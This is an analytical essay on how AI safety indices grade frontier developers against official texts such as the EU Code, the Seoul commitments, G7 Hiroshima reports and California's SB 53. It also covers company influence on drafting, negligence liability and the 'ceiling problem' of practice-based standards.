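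This protection is incomplete because the grader still chooses the text. Of the four items compared earlier, OpenAI's governance framework passes all four under California's law and none under the EU Code. A grader who wanted OpenAI to look good or bad could therefore pick an official text that gave that result.

The best reason to grade a company against a non-binding text is that the company signed it. A company that signs a text has accepted it, so graders don't need to argue that the terms are reasonable. Nobody signed the UK guide. Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 index signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, so a grader who marks those two against the Seoul text needs another justification.

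Official lists also leave things out. The institute grades companies on their strategies for existential safety, meaning control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities, and notes that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this. Companies did worst in this area, where the highest grade was a D+, and a grader who used only official lists would have missed it.

### Three uses of the same text

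In a scored checklist, such as the Cambridge review, every item is worth points and a company loses a fixed number of them for each gap. The institute's grading sheets instead use a reference column, which puts the official wording beside the company's policy and lets reviewers decide how much a gap matters. METR's comparison only sets out the wording. A mark for taking part records only whether a company signed a text or filed a report.

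The institute's 2026 index has marks of this last kind for three government-backed texts:

| Company | G7 Hiroshima report | EU Code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filed | Signed | Signed, framework substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Filed | Signed | Signed, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | Filed | Signed | Signed, implementation in progress |
| Meta | Not filed | Declined | Signed, framework substantially implemented |
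| xAI | Not filed | Safety chapter only | Signed, implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | Not filed | No public stance | Signed, no framework published |
| Mistral | Not filed | Signed | Signed, no framework published |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not filed | No public stance | Not signed |
| DeepSeek | Not filed | No public stance | Not signed |

These marks are easy to verify, but a signature is only a promise, so the institute overstates what it proves by describing its indicator for the Code as showing "voluntary compliance." Its Seoul indicator is more informative because it also covers whether the framework exists and how far the company has carried it out, although Anthropic's status comes from its own survey answer.

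The reviewers seem to have given signatures little weight. Mistral signed both the Code and the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek signed neither, yet both received a D- for information sharing, the area that contains these indicators. Alibaba Cloud, which also signed neither, received a D. The area has ten indicators and no fixed weights, so each reviewer could give a company no credit for a promise it didn't keep, or grade it lower than if it had made no promise.

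The EU Code appears twice in the index, as an indicator and as a reference column. Meta can therefore lose credit once for declining to sign the Code and again when reviewers compare its framework with the Code's text.

### What companies report to the G7

The Hiroshima process began at the 2023 summit of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. It produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire for companies on 7 February 2025 and publishes their answers in full.

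The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions:

| Section | Questions | Example of what a company explains |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risk | 8 | How it tests whether a model is fit to leave development |
| Managing risk and securing information | 8 | How it limits access to unreleased model weights |
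| Transparency about advanced systems | 5 | Which test results it publishes |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | How it shares information about incidents |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 | Whether it uses labels or watermarks |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | What it invests in reducing environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports digital literacy |

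A company could answer all 39 questions and still lack the central part of a safety framework, because none of them requires it to state a threshold or say what would make it stop. The closest questions are about how the company defines "unreasonable risks" and whether it uses metrics to evaluate risk.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. Being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted contrary to its report, but since staff don't verify the substance of the answers, someone else would probably have to discover the problem.

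*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the first 24 reports, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some covered particular models and others a whole company, which made them hard to compare. Most answers were general, and most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans. They described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or other figures that would show whether it worked. Some foundation model developers had the staff to write more but mostly pointed to policies they had already published.

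The study also describes how researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports, and met objections when they interviewed participating organisations and consulted stakeholders. Companies may reasonably object, since a telecommunications firm and a model developer answer the same questions from very different positions. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a company may also resist comparison because it would expose gaps.

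The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. Mistral was among more than 50 organisations that pledged to use it. The OECD's list of published reports, which runs to 19 November 2026, includes new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but none from Mistral. Mistral would therefore get a mark on an indicator that counted pledges but not on one that counted reports.

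The Future of Life Institute attributes the lack of reports from the three Chinese companies to their being based outside the G7. But organisations can also file if their country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, and some from India, South Korea and Israel have done so. China does not appear to meet any of these conditions, so the institute is probably right not to treat the missing reports as refusals.

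### Could guidance set the standard of care?

Official guidance could also matter in court. Under the law of negligence, a company that fails to take reasonable care may have to compensate the people it harms. No US statute fully defines reasonable care for a frontier developer, so a judge or jury would have to decide what it requires. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, predicts that courts will draw on industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony.

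Legal scholars broadly agree that such material would count as evidence without settling the case. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is evidence of care but does not make a company immune from liability. Fryc cites a 2012 ruling by a federal court in Florida that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care".

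Suppose a developer that signed the EU Code gives outside evaluators five business days with a new model. Criminals later use the model to shut down an American hospital, and the hospital sues.

- *Did the developer owe the hospital care?* The law imposes a general duty not to harm others carelessly. The developer could argue that the criminals' actions were unforeseeable, but this would be difficult if its own safety framework described such attacks.
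- *Did it fall short?* The hospital could cite the Code's suggested 20 days and the developer's signature. The developer could reply that the figure is a suggestion in a foreign text, and that its testers had worked quickly.
- *Did the shortfall cause the harm?* The hospital would have to show that a longer test would probably have found the weakness and led to a fix. This may be the hardest part, because it depends on a test nobody ran.

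The UK guide would help the hospital less, because the developer could quote the passage where officials called it a menu. The Seoul pledge would be more useful against a signatory. A total score from a grading study would probably add little, since it mixes the relevant practice with dozens of irrelevant ones. A count of the companies that follow a single practice could matter more. METR's finding that nine of twelve companies had conditions for halting deployment is some evidence of industry custom, and a lawyer could use it against a company that had no such conditions.

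High marks would not protect a company that knew of a danger. Fryc describes cases in which courts looked unfavourably on manufacturers that had followed industry standards, including one that knew of a remaining risk but neither warned people nor fixed it. A developer whose safety framework addressed every item on a government list could be in the same position if its own tests showed that its safeguards often failed.

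Negligence law may not turn guidance into a standard soon. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most claims settle before judgment, that cases can take years, and that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets. In 2024 they found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. Scholars disagree about which kind of liability suits these companies. An article on The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's site, argues for negligence because it is flexible enough to cover internal use and poor security for model weights. Under strict liability, a developer could have to pay however careful it had been, so following official guidance would help it much less.

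Liability may also discourage companies from keeping records that graders would credit. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company afraid of lawsuits may avoid investigating or recording risks, because the records could help a claimant. They suggest that legislators could require the documentation or let it count as evidence of care. They are more cautious about shielding companies that meet a set standard, because a fully shielded company has little reason to do more than the standard requires.

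### Objections and replies

One objection is that graders treat optional practices as duties. This applies strongly to the UK guide, less to the Seoul pledge and hardly at all to items that a statute requires. Graders can partly answer it by allowing a mark of "not applicable" and leaving those items out of the total. Suppose a company earns 60 of 84 points on the Cambridge scale, with zeros on four practices that do not suit its business. Its score is 71%, but leaving out those four practices raises it to 60 out of 76, or 79%. Companies would then be tempted to call every expensive practice unsuitable, so graders would have to judge their reasons, and the checklist would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

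Critics can also object that the scores are falsely precise. The 2026 index ranked Z.ai fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. If three reviewers graded one of the six areas and one of them raised Alibaba Cloud's grade by one step, say from D to D+, its total would rise by about 0.017 and the two companies would swap places. Expert judgement therefore does not remove the problem that affected the Cambridge scores.

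Alaga and colleagues recommend a grade for each criterion, with the graders' reasons and the spread of their answers, and no overall grade. Since readers may average the grades anyway, they suggest a possible formula that multiplies the scores for effectiveness (whether the framework would work), adherence (whether the company will follow it) and assurance (whether outsiders can check), each with its own weight. Multiplying has the advantage that an F, worth zero, reduces the whole result to zero. But the weights have no effect on the ranking, because they multiply every company's result by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader could square it, as with these invented companies:

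| | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Product | Product with effectiveness squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 64 |
| Company B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 | 96 |

Company A scores higher on the simple product, whatever the weights, even though its framework is much less likely to keep people safe. Company B scores higher once effectiveness actually counts for more. A grader could apply the same method to the Seoul commitments, because the rubric's three categories roughly match the three Seoul outcomes.

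The complaint that companies get credit for merely mentioning a topic is harder to answer, since checking only for mentions makes checklists fast and repeatable. Such checks still identify companies that have published nothing. For the others, graders can rewrite the items, as Bogen and colleagues suggest for the G7 report, which has many questions about whether an organisation does something. Instead of checking whether a company ranks its risks, they would look for an explanation of how it does so, "not just claiming it exists". They would also check who has the authority to decide in high-risk situations. Two graders can still agree on the answers to such questions, and a company cannot meet the standard with a sentence of good intentions.

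Finally, once companies know the items on the list, they can add a paragraph for each without changing what they do, and scores will rise across the industry. Sometimes the writing itself helps. Some organisations that filed G7 reports found that the work clarified responsibilities and exposed gaps in their policies. In California, a specific new paragraph also becomes a promise that the state can enforce. But a company that writes "may" and "as appropriate" throughout takes on almost no obligation, and it gets the same points from a grader who only checks whether each item is present. Graders can discourage this by giving no credit for statements that a company could not violate. OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outside experts would then score zero, because OpenAI could comply without ever consulting any.

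## The companies' part in drafting, and the limit it sets

Companies can raise their scores by writing their frameworks to match a published list, and they also helped write some of the lists. Records of meetings, workshops or early copies prove that a company had access to the drafters. Proving that this access changed a text requires an earlier draft, a later draft, and a request from the company that matches the difference between them. Campaigners have assembled this evidence for only a few clauses, all in the EU Code.

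### The UK guide and the Seoul commitments

The UK government wrote that its 2023 guide contained practices that some frontier companies were already following, along with others that academics and civil society groups were considering. Officials had "collaborated and engaged" with the companies, academics and civil society groups throughout the work. The finished guide alone doesn't show which practices the companies proposed, softened or kept out.

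The companies' influence is easiest to see in the choice of subjects. Six of the nine areas repeat what the companies had promised the White House three months earlier, and a seventh, capability scaling, resembles the policy Anthropic had published in September. Officials added the other two, misuse and training data, because they thought managing the risks would probably take more than the companies had already promised. This is some evidence that the companies did not control the list.

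Even less is public about how the Seoul text was written. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) calls it a "voluntary industry initiative", although two governments hosted the summit that produced it. Whoever wrote the first draft, each company could refuse to sign, so the hosts could include only what they thought the companies would accept. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "if at all" fit that explanation, but cautious officials might have added them without prompting from the companies.

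The signatories committed to more than most of them were doing, since only a few had published a safety framework by then. Even a list that draws on the leading companies' practice can require a lot of the others.

### Who met the drafters of the EU Code

The Commission's AI Office had 13 outside experts draft the code. According to the AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them for their expertise and independence, and none was supposed to have a financial interest in the outcome. The experts received 427 submissions in the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, and also drew on "industry best practice" and the experience of model providers.

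The European Commission invited those providers, as the Code's "main addressees", to dedicated workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting. They could also attend the general meetings, the first of which drew almost 1,000 people on 30 September 2024, according to the Commission.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. The organisations could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were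 possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19.

The Commission denied any favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the provider workshops.

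Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence of the workshops, telling the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the AI Act did not require including civil society at all. The drafters also needed to know what companies could measure and how their security worked, and few people outside the companies could tell them. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. It was right about the numbers, but an organisation that can only vote on questions has less influence than one that meets the chairs.

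The companies' access seems to have grown towards the end of drafting. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the drafters published their third version on 11 March 2025, paused after criticism, and consulted providers before releasing the final text on 10 July. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings in this period and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission, so he may have been well informed. But the article is an opinion piece by two advocates of a strict Code, and is weaker evidence than the Commission's own account of the workshops.

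The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the groups were taking a conflict-of-interest complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Wavestone, the lead consultant, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Its two partners were Intellera, which belongs to Accenture, and CEPS, a think tank whose corporate members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. The consultants prepared meetings and, according to the groups' sources, reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Consultants could bias the comments they summarise, but nobody has identified a clause that changed as a result.

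### What changed between the drafts

The best evidence of company influence concerns discrimination. In the second draft, the experts divided risks into systemic ones, which companies had to assess, and additional ones, which they could consider. Google and Microsoft sent member states confidential papers asking, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional group, and the third draft made that change.

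The companies' request probably influenced the change, which came after it and matched it. But the experts may have decided for themselves that discrimination fitted poorly among risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities. The change largely survived in the final Code, where discrimination is not one of the four compulsory risks, only one of the examples that companies draw on when they search for others.

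The copyright measures changed even more. An obligation to check third-party datasets became "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and a ban on uses that infringe copyright became reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Google and Microsoft had complained that the earlier measures would reverse the burden of proof. These changes don't affect a safety grade, because copyright has its own chapter.

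The companies appear to have had less success in the safety chapter. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had also resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, though far less than it resisted the copyright rules. The final chapter still requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions that the companies may or may not have been responsible for.

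Another safety provision was weakened without any known request from a company. Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts included protections for whistleblowers, while the final text only refers to an existing EU directive, which probably would not protect staff in the United States. The drafts do not make clear why this changed.

The companies' strongest leverage was probably their ability to refuse to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. One civil society participant described the drafters' position to the campaigners as giving companies not everything, but "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some officials came to measure the Code's success by the number of large companies that signed, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. Google eventually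 signed, but Meta did not.

When the Code came out, the Commission presented the companies' involvement as an advantage. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen called the text "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

A Member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to excuse companies from recording energy use in some cases, although the AI Act requires it. The Commission replied that it could not correct individual clauses, only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry. Nemitz and Oueslati had argued that the Commission could adopt a more rigorous version without the companies' agreement. If the Commission's narrower reading of its powers is right, any concession that companies won in the drafting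 stays in place until someone revises the Code.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was much more demanding than SB 53. According to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and created a state board to write further rules.

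The penalties would also have been much larger. A first offence could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on computing power to train the model, and a repeat offence up to 30%. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on empirical analysis, and he appointed an expert group to provide it. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley.

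The group reported in June 2025 and recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessments. It compared AI with the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about the harm its products did. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 around the group's recommendations.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 does not explain which of its provisions SB 53 dropped. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the kind of size test he had criticised, and legislators later narrowed it with a revenue test. They left out the state board, the ban on dangerous releases and the duty to be able to shut a model down.

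By July 2025 the advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action were sponsoring SB 53. Common Sense Media and other technology advocacy groups supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Among the developers, Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI supported it only after the governor had signed it.

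Legislators did amend it. The table compares the July version, including the committee's own proposed amendments, with the law that Newsom signed in September.

| Subject | July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Ability to shut a model down | The developer discloses whether it has it | Not among the required subjects |
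| Theft of model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Cyberattacks within "catastrophic risk" | Attacks that a model carries out or assists | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

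Only the last change made the law stricter. The new wording on loss of control mattered within a year. Under the July text, OpenAI would probably have had to report the 2026 attack on Hugging Face if anyone lost money or property, but the attack fits the enacted definition poorly.

Most of these changes suited the bill's opponents, but the public record of positions on the bill does not show who asked for each change. The most telling change is the removal of the audit clause, because the committee had based that clause on a recommendation from the governor's own experts. CSIS found that modest bills became law while demanding ones failed. Company influence would produce that pattern, but legislators who had just seen a similar bill vetoed might have trimmed this one without any lobbying. New York and Illinois copied much of the resulting law, including any concessions to companies.

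### The ceiling problem in numbers

In explaining its support for SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law formalises "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Critics of company involvement worry that this creates a ceiling problem. If a list includes only things that at least one company already does, the scores rank companies against one another but cannot show that the best of them is safe enough.

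Suppose a government lists ten practices, each already in use somewhere in the industry, but keeping the risk acceptable takes those ten and five more that nobody has tried. The three companies in this example are invented.

| | Practices followed | Score on the official list of 10 | Share of the 15 practices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 9 | 90% | 60% |
| Company B | 7 | 70% | 47% |
| Company C | 4 | 40% | 27% |

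Company A would get an A on the scale the Cambridge researchers used in 2023, and it would get the same grade if safety required only the ten practices. A reader who sees only the 90% can't tell whether Company A is missing one practice or six.

The problem also affects how strict each item is. If the most generous company gives outside testers 25 days, a list that follows current practice will require 25 days at most. A company that gives 25 days gets full marks, even if testers would need 60 days to find a dangerous ability.

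The example also shows that such a list can include more practices than any one company follows. Company A, the best of the three, still lacks a practice that Company B or Company C has adopted.

### Do the texts stay under the ceiling?

The UK guide included practices that none of the six graded companies met. Officials had taken ideas from academics and civil society groups as well as from companies. They may have felt free to do so because no company had to comply with the guide.

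The EU Code also goes beyond current practice in places, despite the provider workshops. SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that none of twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. Signatories to the Code normally may not delay publication of such findings by more than 30 business days. The study also scored nine of the companies at zero, and the other three at no more than 10%, on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The Code requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones.

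California's law fits the ceiling problem most closely. It requires large developers to describe their approach to subjects that, for the most part, the leading companies had already written about. The law's penalties for broken promises were new.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI tried to avoid the ceiling by taking its criteria mainly from other high-risk industries, such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Its researchers graded each framework on 65 criteria. A company scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We may" earned less than "we will". One criterion was whether a company states the most risk it will accept for each kind of danger, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such limits.

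The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

The researchers then built an imaginary company that does whatever the best real company does on each criterion. They call its score the "peer ceiling":

| Group of criteria, equally weighted | Median company | Best current practices combined |
|---|---|---|
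| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

If a regulator asked only for the best commitments that companies have already made, which together score 54% on SaferAI's scale, 54% would become full marks. Anthropic's score would rise from 34% to 63%, Cohere's from 8% to 15%, and the median to 33%. The ranking would stay the same, but every score would nearly double, and the grades would no longer show the 46 points that no company earns.

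The same figures are a reason not to dismiss practice-based lists. Anthropic would still fall well short of full marks, and the median company would have to triple its score to earn them.

A company that copied the best practices of other AI companies would score lowest on analysing and evaluating risks, the group of criteria that includes thresholds. SaferAI suggests that good methods for this may not exist yet. Governance methods are well established, but companies have mostly not adopted them. For example, G42 scored 90% for having a formal risk committee of managers, while nine companies scored zero.

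SaferAI says in the study that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's marks, including the top mark for external audits, need to be read with some care. A framework written with the graders' help is likely to cover what they look for, so part of the 75% for governance may reflect SaferAI's advice more than what AI companies would have done by themselves.

A score of 100% would not prove that a company was safe either. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational and checks whether commitments are present, not whether they would work. Criteria from aviation and nuclear power raise the standard, but only to what those industries have learned, largely from accidents. The study argues that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no second chance to learn from them.

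### A ceiling that can fall

A standard that follows current practice can also become weaker. Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework used to describe one threshold as a model that sped up AI research to about twice its 2020 to 2024 pace. Version 3.0 replaced this with "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, which is harder to test. In a February 2025 draft, xAI promised to let outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it wrote only that it "may" give them unredacted documents.

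Several companies also measure their risk against their competitors'. If one lowers its safeguards, the others can point to it and do the same. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage to rivals with weaker safeguards. That may be true, but a regulator who then updates the list to match those weaker safeguards would lower its standard too.

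The EU Code partly has this problem, because it defines best practice as whatever providers accept as best at the time. Its rule on acceptable risk makes no allowance for competitors, which gives the AI Office a firmer standard to hold a company to.

### The case for starting from current practice

Despite these problems, governments have good reasons to begin with what companies already do. If one company follows a practice, others will find it hard to argue that it is impossible, although a measure that works for Microsoft may not suit a company with a hundred employees. Governments also depend on companies for knowledge. The Californian expert group noted that developers have the most complete information about what their models can do and how they might fail. Officials who wrote a list without them might ask for tests that don't work.

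Companies are also more willing to accept such a list. Sixteen signed in Seoul, and California passed a law after a stricter bill failed. Their acceptance matters most when a text is voluntary. In the EU, a company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, so the Commission needed Google's agreement less than the UK and South Korea did.

But governments should not treat current practice as the limit of what is possible. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Google once claimed it could not handle people's requests to remove search results about themselves, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They add that car makers have a long history of calling new emission limits excessive and meeting them soon afterwards.

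The strongest argument is that a government can start with an undemanding list and strengthen it later, as Illinois did when it copied California's ten subjects and added a yearly audit. California's own review process is narrower. Its Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of the companies and models the law covers, not to the ten subjects.

### Whether the minimum becomes the maximum

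A legal minimum helps if it lifts the weakest companies while the others stay where they are, but does harm if the others drop down to it. Suppose three companies make nine, six and two safety promises, 17 in all, and a new law requires three. The total rises to 18 if only the weakest company reacts, but falls to nine if all three settle on the minimum. The promise gained might still be worth more than some of those lost, for instance if it gave the weakest company its first plan for dealing with a stolen model.

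So far SB 53 looks like a minimum that companies can exceed, because Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents for the law and kept their older policies as voluntary ones. But the voluntary commitments have no protection, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from its voluntary policy within two months of SB 53 taking effect. The law probably did not cause this, since it never required such a promise and Anthropic cited competition as its reason.

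The law can only help with companies that had no framework, because large developers must now have one. Whether that is worth more than the leading companies' promises depends on which companies build the most dangerous models. For now, those are mostly companies that already had frameworks.

The next list may stay even closer to what companies are willing to do. In the White House accord of September 2026, the executives of six companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices themselves.
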